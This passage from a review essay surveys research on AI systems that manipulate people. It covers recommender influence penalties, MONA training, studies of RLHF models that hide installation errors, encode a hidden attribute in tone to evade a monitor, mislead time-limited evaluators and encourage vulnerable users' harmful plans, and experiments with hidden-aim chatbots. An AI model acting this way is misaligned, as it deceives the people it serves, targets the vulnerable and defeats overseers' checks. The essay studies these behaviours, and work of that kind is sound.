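The drawback is that the system no longer has an incentive to repair harm it has done. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that undoing one's effects is sometimes desirable and doing nothing isn't always safe. If a recommender has convinced someone of a false rumour, most people would want it to correct the belief.

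| Approach | Harmful side effects | Welcome changes | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise influence | Discourages those that the user model predicts | Discourages these too, unless they match a safe shift | A user model, safe shifts and weights |
| Ignore influence on delicate state | Allows them, and ignores their costs | Allows them by accident but never plans for them | A causal graph, a model of the delicate state and a default |
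| Shorten the horizon | Allows them, and ignores their later costs | Allows them by accident but can't plan for slow ones | A number of steps |

Shortening the planning horizon is the easiest of these methods to apply because it requires neither a user model nor an estimate of what people would have been like without the system's influence. But the myopic recommender in Carroll et al. (2022) still pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, and a short horizon can also lead a system to overvalue clickbait.

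Of these approaches, only a penalty acts against harmful side effects, but it is also the most likely to keep people from changing. If it relies on people's initial preferences, it risks locking them in. In an example from Carroll and colleagues (2024), a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the user endorsed them at the start.

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting influence rather than penalizing it. Their constraint caps both how far a person's preferences may be from the baseline at any moment and the total of these distances over time. The baseline can vary with the setting. An educational program, for example, might be compared with a human tutor, so students could change a great deal as long as a good tutor would have changed them in much the same way.

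As written, the constraint has two flaws. The cap is meant to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so a system could make the full permitted change in one step. The formula also compares average preferences. If the designer averages across users, the formula would show no influence when a recommender pushes half of its centrist users to the left and the other half equally far to the right. Measuring the distance for each user before averaging would fix the second problem.

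### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A system that looks only one step ahead will miss many useful plans. In a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of them with *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). MONA trains the agent only on the reward for its current action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can then learn long plans, provided that the overseer understands the purpose of each step.

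The paper uses a causal influence diagram to show how this changes the agent's incentives. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all its future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing from changing a user today to collect more clicks next month.

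The result then depends heavily on the overseer, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation illustrates. Under MONA, their recommender would get no credit for the extra clicks that follow once a user is polarised, so it would show the strong left user left-wing posts from the start. But an overseer who believed that exposure to opposing views is healthy might give right-wing posts a bonus larger than the 0.3 clicks lost by showing each one. The recommender would then show those posts and polarise the user with the overseer's approval.

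Farquhar and colleagues (2025) tested MONA in three environments, none of which involved changing a person's preferences. The closest to manipulation was a loan-approval task for the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it.

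With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary without the monitor detecting it. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when they were Welsh. With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the model's performance, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

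The problem came back when approval depended on results. In one variant, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on the quality of the copy's loan decision. The model being trained learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries. This suggests a risk in basing a recommender's approval on users' satisfaction measured a month later, since that would again reward the recommender for changing users.

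MONA also does nothing to prevent manipulation that works in a single step, such as flattering a user in one reply. An agent trained with it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, and will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, on the grounds that developers could still detect and correct most of those systems' bad behaviour.

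An overseer can't judge every recommendation, so a practical version would need a learned model of approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests such a model in the simplest of the three environments, where an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole and can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in a second box. In the original project's data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

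With the best learned approval model, the agent never cheated either, but it did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. Training ran for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned much. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few chances to show whether it would cheat.

Heath's approval model learned from examples of both intended behaviour and cheating, and subtracted the predicted chance of cheating from the predicted chance of intended behaviour. This loses part of MONA's appeal, which is that nobody has to recognise the bad strategy in advance. The method would also be hard to apply to a recommender, because someone would first have to label which changes in people's preferences count as cheating.

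## Language models trained on human approval

A recommender picks items from a catalogue, whereas a chatbot's actions are sentences it composes. These sentences affect people mainly by changing what they believe and how much they trust the chatbot, so beliefs and trust play the role that tastes played in the recommender models. The reward also comes from a different source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the source is a model that predicts which of two replies people will prefer. Companies can also train on users' own ratings, such as a thumbs-up, which are free to collect. In both cases, the reward depends on the judgment of the people whose beliefs and trust the replies can change.

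### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who can't see everything an assistant did. Let s be the full history of a task and G(s) its true value to the rater, who sees only a log, o. After reading the log, the rater assigns each possible history a probability B(s | o), and values the log at V(o), the average of G under those probabilities. The rater chooses between logs by the logit rule, using V in place of G. Standard RLHF assumes raters saw everything, so it learns V instead of G and trains the assistant to produce logs that look good.

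Lang and colleagues call the amount by which a rater overvalues a history the overestimation error, and the amount by which they undervalue it the underestimation error. They then define two ways in which a trained assistant can go wrong, compared with the assistant that is truly best for the rater:

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the trained assistant by more on average, and it looks better to them.
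- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the trained assistant by less on average, but it is truly worse.

They prove that RLHF leads to at least one of these failures if each history always produces the same log and the best-looking behaviour differs from the truly best behaviour.

In one of their examples, an assistant has installed a graphics driver and can either stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. Stopping is worth 1, success 11 and failure −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5. The table shows average values for two combinations of the chance of success and the rater's suspicion. Suspicion is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

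| Behaviour | True value (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Value to the rater | True value (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When an installation is fairly likely to succeed, hiding errors looks best to the rater, even though logging them is better. This is called deceptive inflation. When success is unlikely, the assistant should stop, but a suspicious rater interprets the lack of output as a hidden failure. RLHF then trains the assistant to attempt an installation that is very unlikely to succeed, just to show that it has nothing to hide. This is called overjustification.

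A more suspicious rater fixes the problem when success is fairly likely. If the rater believes there is more than a 0.83 probability that a silent log hides a failure, the model no longer gains by hiding errors. But when the chance of success is below one third, RLHF doesn't lead to the right behaviour at any level of suspicion.

The gap between V and G disappears on average if the rater knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Hiding errors therefore wouldn't work on an ideal Bayesian who knew how the assistant had chosen the information. But it can work on a rater who makes no mistakes in reasoning, because it exploits the rater's ignorance about the assistant.

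Developers could try to correct for this by including the rater's beliefs in the learning algorithm. In four test cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this produced the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so developers can't infer from the rater's choices how much the rater values success with suppression and success without it. Developers would also need to know raters' beliefs, which vary from person to person.

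### Evaluators with three minutes to check an answer

A rater can also miss things for lack of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training leads models to exploit this. They used models with about seven billion parameters, which were small even then. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program.

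For the reading task, the team trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to learn a reward, so they rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests. This imitated how evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs.

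| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. With the reward based on similar arguments, evaluators did worse than chance.

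Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The flawed reward is a better explanation, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models gave more correct outputs and their wrong ones misled people far less often.

After RLHF, the reading models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one comparison of two wrong programs, the one written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the other passed 58.3%.

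This is the most direct evidence in this literature that training on approval can exploit bounded rationality in real people. It is also unusually easy to interpret because the tasks have right answers and the model before RLHF serves as the baseline. The study didn't test how much the effect would shrink if evaluators had more time or skill.

Wen and colleagues also did not have to show that the models intended to mislead anyone. They tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model trained to sabotage programs on cue, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

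### Users who reward harmful replies

A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on evaluators in general. Users, however, tell a chatbot about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, whether a model would learn to treat some users worse than others. They simulated the users because training a chatbot to harm real ones would be unethical and expensive.

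| Setting | Situation of the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

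The model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The model talked to simulated users, starting from a pool of about 128,000 opening situations.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down.
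4. They updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired comparisons.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist was considering taking medication from work and selling it to pay for gambling. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested ways to avoid getting caught. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

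At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers mixed these vulnerable users with others who preferred sound advice. The model could see notes describing the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

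An example with invented ratings shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average rating is 7.94 when everyone gets sound advice and 8.02 when only the vulnerable users get encouragement instead. A company might never notice a gain of 0.08, but the policy that maximises ratings includes the targeting. A model that was unsure who was vulnerable would get the highest average rating by encouraging anyone more than 60% likely to be vulnerable.

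The model learned to target vulnerable users without an explicit description of who was gullible. When half of the users were vulnerable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red. In another test, the openings were identical, so the model could learn about users only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with other users.

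Neither remedy that Williams and colleagues tried was reliable. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. These tests were already failing to detect the problem, since the trained model scored about the same as the original when 2% of users were vulnerable.

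The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. Four versions of this filter often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to remove these conversations, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors.

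A shorter planning horizon wouldn't have prevented any of this, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The team also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

The main limitation is that the researchers told the simulated users what to reward. They also made the booking tool fail every time, and in the advice setting the harmful choice always turned out well for the user. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how many real people would approve of such replies. But it shows that an ordinary training method can find and target these people, if they exist and reveal themselves somehow. Approval has also rewarded bad replies outside simulations, as in the excessively flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. However, the harm rates that Williams and colleagues measured come from 2024 models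 far weaker than current ones.

### Tracing a person's beliefs through a conversation

The simulated users in that experiment were prompted language models, which can be poor substitutes for people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a simulated person with explicit beliefs that change after each message. They compared it with people who discussed claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5 and reported their own level of agreement after each message. In one group of 84 people, 44 barely changed their minds. The other 40 tended to change their level of agreement a lot early on, then partly reverse that change.

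The simulated person is a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs whose probabilities depend on one another. One belief is the claim under discussion, and a few others are relevant to it, such as whether short videos reduce attention spans. Each simulated person is also susceptible to logic, emotion or authority. The researchers used language models to propose the related beliefs and to estimate how likely an American adult is to hold each combination.

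After each message, a language model splits the persuader's argument into at most five separate points. It scores each point for its support for the persuader's side (p, from 0 to 1), its relevance to each belief (r, from 0 to 1) and its use of logic, emotion and authority. The point's force, φ, weights the last three scores by the simulated person's susceptibilities. The update then uses:

f = φr/3

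u = 2(p − 0.5)

The likelihood ratio is 1 + fu if u is positive and 1/(1 + f|u|) if u is negative. In the simplest case, where the persuader supports the claim and the belief makes the claim more likely, the model multiplies the odds of the belief by this ratio. The model then updates the other beliefs accordingly, and a language model writes the person's reply.

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.40 to the idea that short videos reduce attention spans. The persuader makes a point with p = 0.9, r = 0.8 and φ = 1.5, so f is 0.4, u is 0.8 and the ratio is 1.32. This raises the person's probability for the idea to 0.47. If the claim about social media has a probability of 0.66 when the idea is true and 0.34 when it is false, agreement with the claim rises only from 0.47 to 0.49.

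The equations don't discount repetition. If the language model scored the same point identically four times, the belief would reach 0.67. The simulated person would then neglect correlation, like the judge who treats copies of a report as independent evidence. Some people may make this mistake, but Moore and colleagues didn't estimate how strongly each person neglects correlation.

Evidence on how well the model fits is mixed. When GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked, the Bayesian network scored 81.3 out of 100 and real people scored 80.0. A language model scored 64.7 with an ordinary prompt and 64.2 when the prompt also described the network. Because a language model produced these ratings, they may not show how closely the results match human behavior.

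In a harder test, Moore and colleagues gave each simulator the initial beliefs of real people and compared the outcomes with those of other people who started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian network and 0.145 for both language models. The test covered a single claim, and they treat the small difference as a pilot result.

The network was much better at ignoring persuasion that contained no argument. The researchers tested a naive persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Both language-model simulators changed their beliefs more in response to the naive persuader than to GPT-5's arguments, while the Bayesian network changed its beliefs less. In a comparison of six persuaders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the naive one ranked first with one language-model simulator, second with the other, and last with the Bayesian network. A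 system trained against an inaccurate simulated user could therefore learn tactics that wouldn't work on people, which is another reason to be cautious about the rates of harm in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

The model omits threats to a person's identity and trust built over a relationship. It also has no welfare standard. Most of the claims are matters of opinion, so a change in belief isn't in itself a harm or a benefit.

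### Benchmarks that classify tactics

Another approach is to look for manipulative tactics in what a chatbot says, without modelling the person. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 scenarios on topics such as shopping, emotional support and life planning. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics, such as false urgency, fabrication and encouraging dependence. When scoring, it could read the tested model's private reasoning as well as its replies.

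Four models had average totals above 30 out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it was among the most capable of the 13 models overall, so greater capability doesn't have to mean more manipulative tactics. No model flatly denied facts in any of the 13,000 conversations.

The benchmark can also show how instructions affect tactics. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy lowered its average scores by 1.41 for encouraging dependence and by 1.03 for emotional blackmail. Telling it to pursue goals such as steering the user's choice or prolonging the conversation raised those scores by 0.70 and 0.36. Neither instruction made much difference to how well users resisted GPT-5.4.

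Yue and colleagues measure this resistance with an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means the simulated user kept fully independent judgement. In averages for each model and scenario type, resistance was much lower where the total tactic score was higher (correlation −0.89). But one of the 15 tactics, strategic sandbagging, was associated with higher resistance, so finding a tactic in a conversation doesn't show that it worked.

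CogManip describes the user's personality but has no equation for how the user's beliefs change. It doesn't specify what the user would have decided without the chatbot, or which decision would have been best. It can therefore find suspicious behaviour in a new model quickly, but it can't measure a loss like the 0.61 in the late-night video example. Moore and colleagues' model, by contrast, traces changes in belief but doesn't classify them as manipulative.

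### What carries over from recommenders

The logit rule applies easily here, with approval in place of clicks. The instrumental control incentive also applies, because the reply can affect the user's beliefs, which can affect the rating. Other parts are harder to measure.

| Part of the recommender models | Counterpart for a chatbot | Available measure |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that drift | Beliefs that change during a conversation | People's own reports, though repeated questions may affect the answers |
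| Loyalty to the service | Trust in the chatbot | None in these models |
| A random recommender as the baseline | No obvious equivalent, since random replies would be gibberish | The model before training, or a conversation about something else |
| The value of items under safe preferences | The value of a reply to the user | Correctness, where there is a right answer |

The choice of baseline changes what an experiment measures. Wen and colleagues compared a model with the same model before RLHF, which isolates the effect of that training. Moore and colleagues used a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, which isolates the effect of arguing about the claim. A model that was already misleading before RLHF could look harmless in the first comparison and still be found to change many people's minds in the second.

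Path-specific objectives are poorly suited to chatbots. If a chatbot's reward excludes every effect that passes through the user's beliefs, a clear explanation gets no more reward than a confusing one. The designer would have to specify which beliefs the chatbot may change, or distinguish good reasons for changing them from bad ones. A chatbot can also change what people want, which dynamic-reward models allow for, but none of these experiments measured that.

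Trust is the most important missing variable. A chatbot could earn trust with months of accurate answers and then benefit from it when giving a single misleading answer. Lang and colleagues' suspicion parameter comes closest to representing trust, but it is fixed, so their rater never becomes warier after discovering a hidden failure. If suspicion could grow, hiding errors might stop benefiting the chatbot after the first few discoveries, much as the platform in the glossiness model loses its advantage once users learn to distrust its offers.

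## Experiments with human participants

In the simulations of recommenders, researchers wrote the rules for how users respond. Real people may be too varied, or too sensible, for a system to exploit in the same way. Experiments can test this by having a system learn from people's actual choices, or by having people talk to a chatbot that has a hidden aim.

### An adversary trained on people's choices

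The closest test comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Their method has three steps:

1. They recorded people doing a simple task and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the results.
2. They used this network as a stand-in for a person while training a second system, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary earned a reward when the stand-in behaved as the researchers wanted.
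3. They tested the adversary on new people.

In one task, participants chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice, they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, with the aim of getting people to choose a target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The stand-in learned from 484 people. The adversary then got 157 new people to choose the target 70% of the time, whereas people with no preference would choose it 50% of the time.

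Simulated games show how the adversary did this. It first assigned rewards to the target square repeatedly. It then used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

Each adversary was more successful against the type of player it was trained for. Against a simulated player that used Q-learning, the adversary trained on human data achieved 55%, while the one trained against Q-learning achieved about 74%. Against the stand-in for people, the adversary trained against Q-learning achieved 58%, while the one trained for that stand-in achieved 76%.

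Participants saw only the results of their own choices, so preferring the square that had rewarded them was a sensible response to misleading evidence. This preference didn't necessarily cost them money. Someone who always chose the target would collect 25 rewards, the same as the average for someone who tossed a coin each time. The paper reports how often participants chose the target, but not how much they lost by doing so.

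Another task gives clearer evidence of a human limitation. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and couldn't see how people responded. After training on data from 770 people, it put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes. A new group of 139 people averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Someone with perfect attention and self-control would make no errors in either order, so the extra errors come from limits in those abilities.

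In the third task, people received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to the adversary. The experiment tripled whatever they sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. The stand-in learned from 232 people whose partner made random repayments. Two adversaries used this same model of human behaviour. The first aimed to maximise its own earnings. Playing against 209 new people, it repaid generously at first to win their trust, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. The second aimed to equalise the two players' earnings, and the gap was smaller for its 155 participants than for people who received random repayments.

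### Learned models and hand-built ones

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the task with two squares and launched a competition between psychological principles and quantitative models for influencing choice. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that a quantitative model was the most successful.

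The competition tested its algorithms on 3,521 people. One of them, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, relied on people's attraction to patterns. It rewarded the target side at steadily growing intervals and suspended this pattern when participants chose the other side. An algorithm based on a known tendency is easier to interpret than a neural network because researchers can ask whether following that tendency is a mistake.

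A learned model also did better than a hand-built one in *Learning to Lie* (2025), which tested AI assistants that attacked the teams they were advising. The assistants behaved normally for 10 rounds and then tried to worsen the team's decisions for 15. Among 13 teams whose assistant used a learned model of the team, scores fell statistically significantly below what their first 10 rounds predicted. The fall wasn't statistically significant among 12 teams whose assistant used a hand-built psychological model.

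### Assistants with a hidden aim

These tasks are far simpler than asking a chatbot for advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. The researchers designed one option in each decision to be best and the other three to be harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

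All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one tried to help the user. The manipulative one had instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. It would score 100 points for that option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the best one. The third assistant had the same instructions as the manipulative one, plus a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with tactics |
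|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: harmful shifts | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: beneficial shifts | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: harmful shifts | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: beneficial shifts | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful shifts in purchases, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the manipulative one. The gap between the assistants is large in both sets of figures. However, a "harmful shift" includes switching from one harmful option to another, so it doesn't always mean the person ended up with a worse choice.

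Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, because adding the list of tactics made little difference. But the manipulative assistant without the list was also told to consider vulnerabilities linked to the user's personality, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the hidden objective from the effect of that instruction. It also has no assistant that openly argues for the same harmful option, so it can't show how much the concealment mattered.

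### Manipulative cues and changes of belief

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured manipulative language separately from its apparent effects. Its nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro covered public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

About a third of participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them. The rest read cards that favoured one side. Participants reported their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, then had chances to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to try a food supplement.

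In the policy studies, another language model checked the replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other model. Yet the two models had statistically indistinguishable effects on people's policy views and actions. Both had more effect than the cards on three of the four measures.

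Results in the other domains were less uniform. In finance, the model instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing views or getting people to invest their bonus. In health, it reversed more people's views than the other model or the cards did, and the model without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so results from one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

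People changed their views less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or encouraged the person to distrust their surroundings. These are correlations, so they don't show which tactics work. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between tactics and belief change. In the study, called PUPPET, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the condition, the assistant had a harmful hidden aim, a prosocial one or none, and either did or didn't use the participant's personal details.

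Participants rated their agreement with a related statement before and after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings moved by 15.7 points on average. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the assistant had a harmful aim.

The researchers applied nine scores from existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much beliefs changed, and the correlation was just 0.137. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04.

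There are two reasons not to conclude that tactics have no effect. The main comparison used only the size of the change, not its direction, so it treated people repelled by a guilt trip the same as people persuaded by one. Tactics are also hard to label. Two trained people chose the same label for only 55% of the replies they checked.

Language models that read the whole conversation did better at predicting the change, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 when they had no personal details about the participant. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points, slightly lower than that of Gemini-2.0-Flash (15.9) or Llama-3.1-70B (16.6). Newer models may predict better.

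### Separating error, ignorance and covertness

The experiments measured different parts of a formal account of manipulation and assumed others.

| Study | Human model | Welfare standard | Baseline | What the system optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Measured: learned from choices and tested on new people | Assumed: the rules and payoffs of each task | Measured for two tasks; assumed to be an even split for the two squares | Set by the training reward |
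| Sabour and colleagues | None that predicts choices in advance | Assumed: the option researchers designed to be best | Measured: a neutral assistant | Set by instructions |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | None | None: it measured movement towards an assigned side | Measured: one-sided cards | Set by instructions |
| Shen and colleagues | Tested: language models' predictions of belief change | Assumed: researchers classified aims as harmful or prosocial | Measured: assistants without a hidden aim | Set by instructions |

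None of the four studies measured participants' interests independently. In the DeepMind health studies, for example, people chose between a fast-acting supplement with a higher risk of side effects and a slower one with a lower risk. Either choice could be reasonable, so changing someone's choice isn't evidence of harm.

A change of belief also doesn't show a failure of reason. Someone who hears a good argument that AI tools can help students should become more confident that they can. The DeepMind researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it could reflect either persuasion or manipulation. A bad choice doesn't show a failure of reason either if the person lacked relevant information. Sabour and colleagues' participants, for example, didn't know that the assistant scored points for bad advice.

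A lower payoff doesn't show that the influence was covert. People who lost money to the selfish adversary in the trust task could see every repayment, including the sharp reductions. Sabour and colleagues provide some direct evidence about awareness. When they asked for general impressions, 13.2% of people who had discussed purchases with the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those who had discussed them with the version with a list of tactics. Others may have noticed without mentioning it.

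In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) modelled how people use an AI system's explanations of its recommendations, then altered the explanations to make people's decisions less fair, for example by encouraging them to underestimate women's incomes. Fairness fell significantly in three of four tasks, but participants rated the altered explanations about as useful and transparent as ordinary ones. This suggests that they didn't notice the changes, although the survey asked about usefulness and trust rather than tampering. When Li and Yin used the same method to encourage correct decisions, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks.

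A more direct approach is to reveal the influence to some people and not to others. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) did this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. During the conversation, some of them saw labels that identified the chatbot's tactics and aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim than the beliefs of people who didn't see the labels.

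The chatbot's influence therefore depended heavily on people not knowing what it was doing. But an ideal reasoner would also trust an adviser less after learning of a hidden aim, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot exploited a bias. The labels also explained the possible harms, which gave people a new argument against the advice. Because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the experiment can't show whether such labels would make people reject good advice too.

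### A design that could separate exploitation from persuasion

To show that a system exploits a bias, an experiment must measure the bias before the system acts, then vary the bias or the tactic while keeping the relevant facts the same. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) varies the tactic. Its 120 participants each completed twelve tasks with a chatbot that was either neutral or used a tactic, such as emotional urgency, at a set intensity. This design allows comparisons within the same person, but showing that the tactic causes mistakes also requires tasks with a right answer.

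Suppose participants play a game of 20 rounds for money and must buy one of two help plans. Plan A costs $3. Plan B costs 25 cents per round, or $5 in total, and is otherwise identical. All fees come out of the same final payment, so anyone who chooses plan B ends up with $2 less than they would have with plan A. An assistant earns a commission when participants choose plan B.

Before the game, researchers measure how badly each person misjudges repeated fees. They could describe the same cost once as a fee per round and once as a total, then use the gap between the person's two valuations, which is a measure of deliberative competence. They then randomly assign people to an assistant that states both prices plainly or one that states the same prices but stresses that plan B costs "only 25 cents".

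For comparison, another group gets a version of plan B that includes a hint worth $4, and the assistant truthfully points this out. This is ordinary persuasion, because the hint is a good reason to pay $2 more. The two kinds of influence should produce different results:

| Test | Stressing the small fee | Pointing out the valuable hint |
|---|---|---|
| Compare people who misjudge fees with people who don't | Larger effect on people who misjudge fees | Similar effect on both groups |
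| Show the total cost of each plan | Effect mostly disappears | Effect remains |
| Calculate what people gain or lose by switching to plan B | Lose $2 | Gain $2 |

Telling some participants about the commission would separately test the role of covertness. If stressing the small fee still works on them, the tactic exploits an error without depending on a hidden motive.

Researchers could also test whether a system learns to target individual errors. They would train the assistant only to earn commissions and give it each person's results from the fee test. For half of the new participants, they would secretly swap in someone else's results. If people lost more when the assistant had their own results, it would have learned to target their individual errors.

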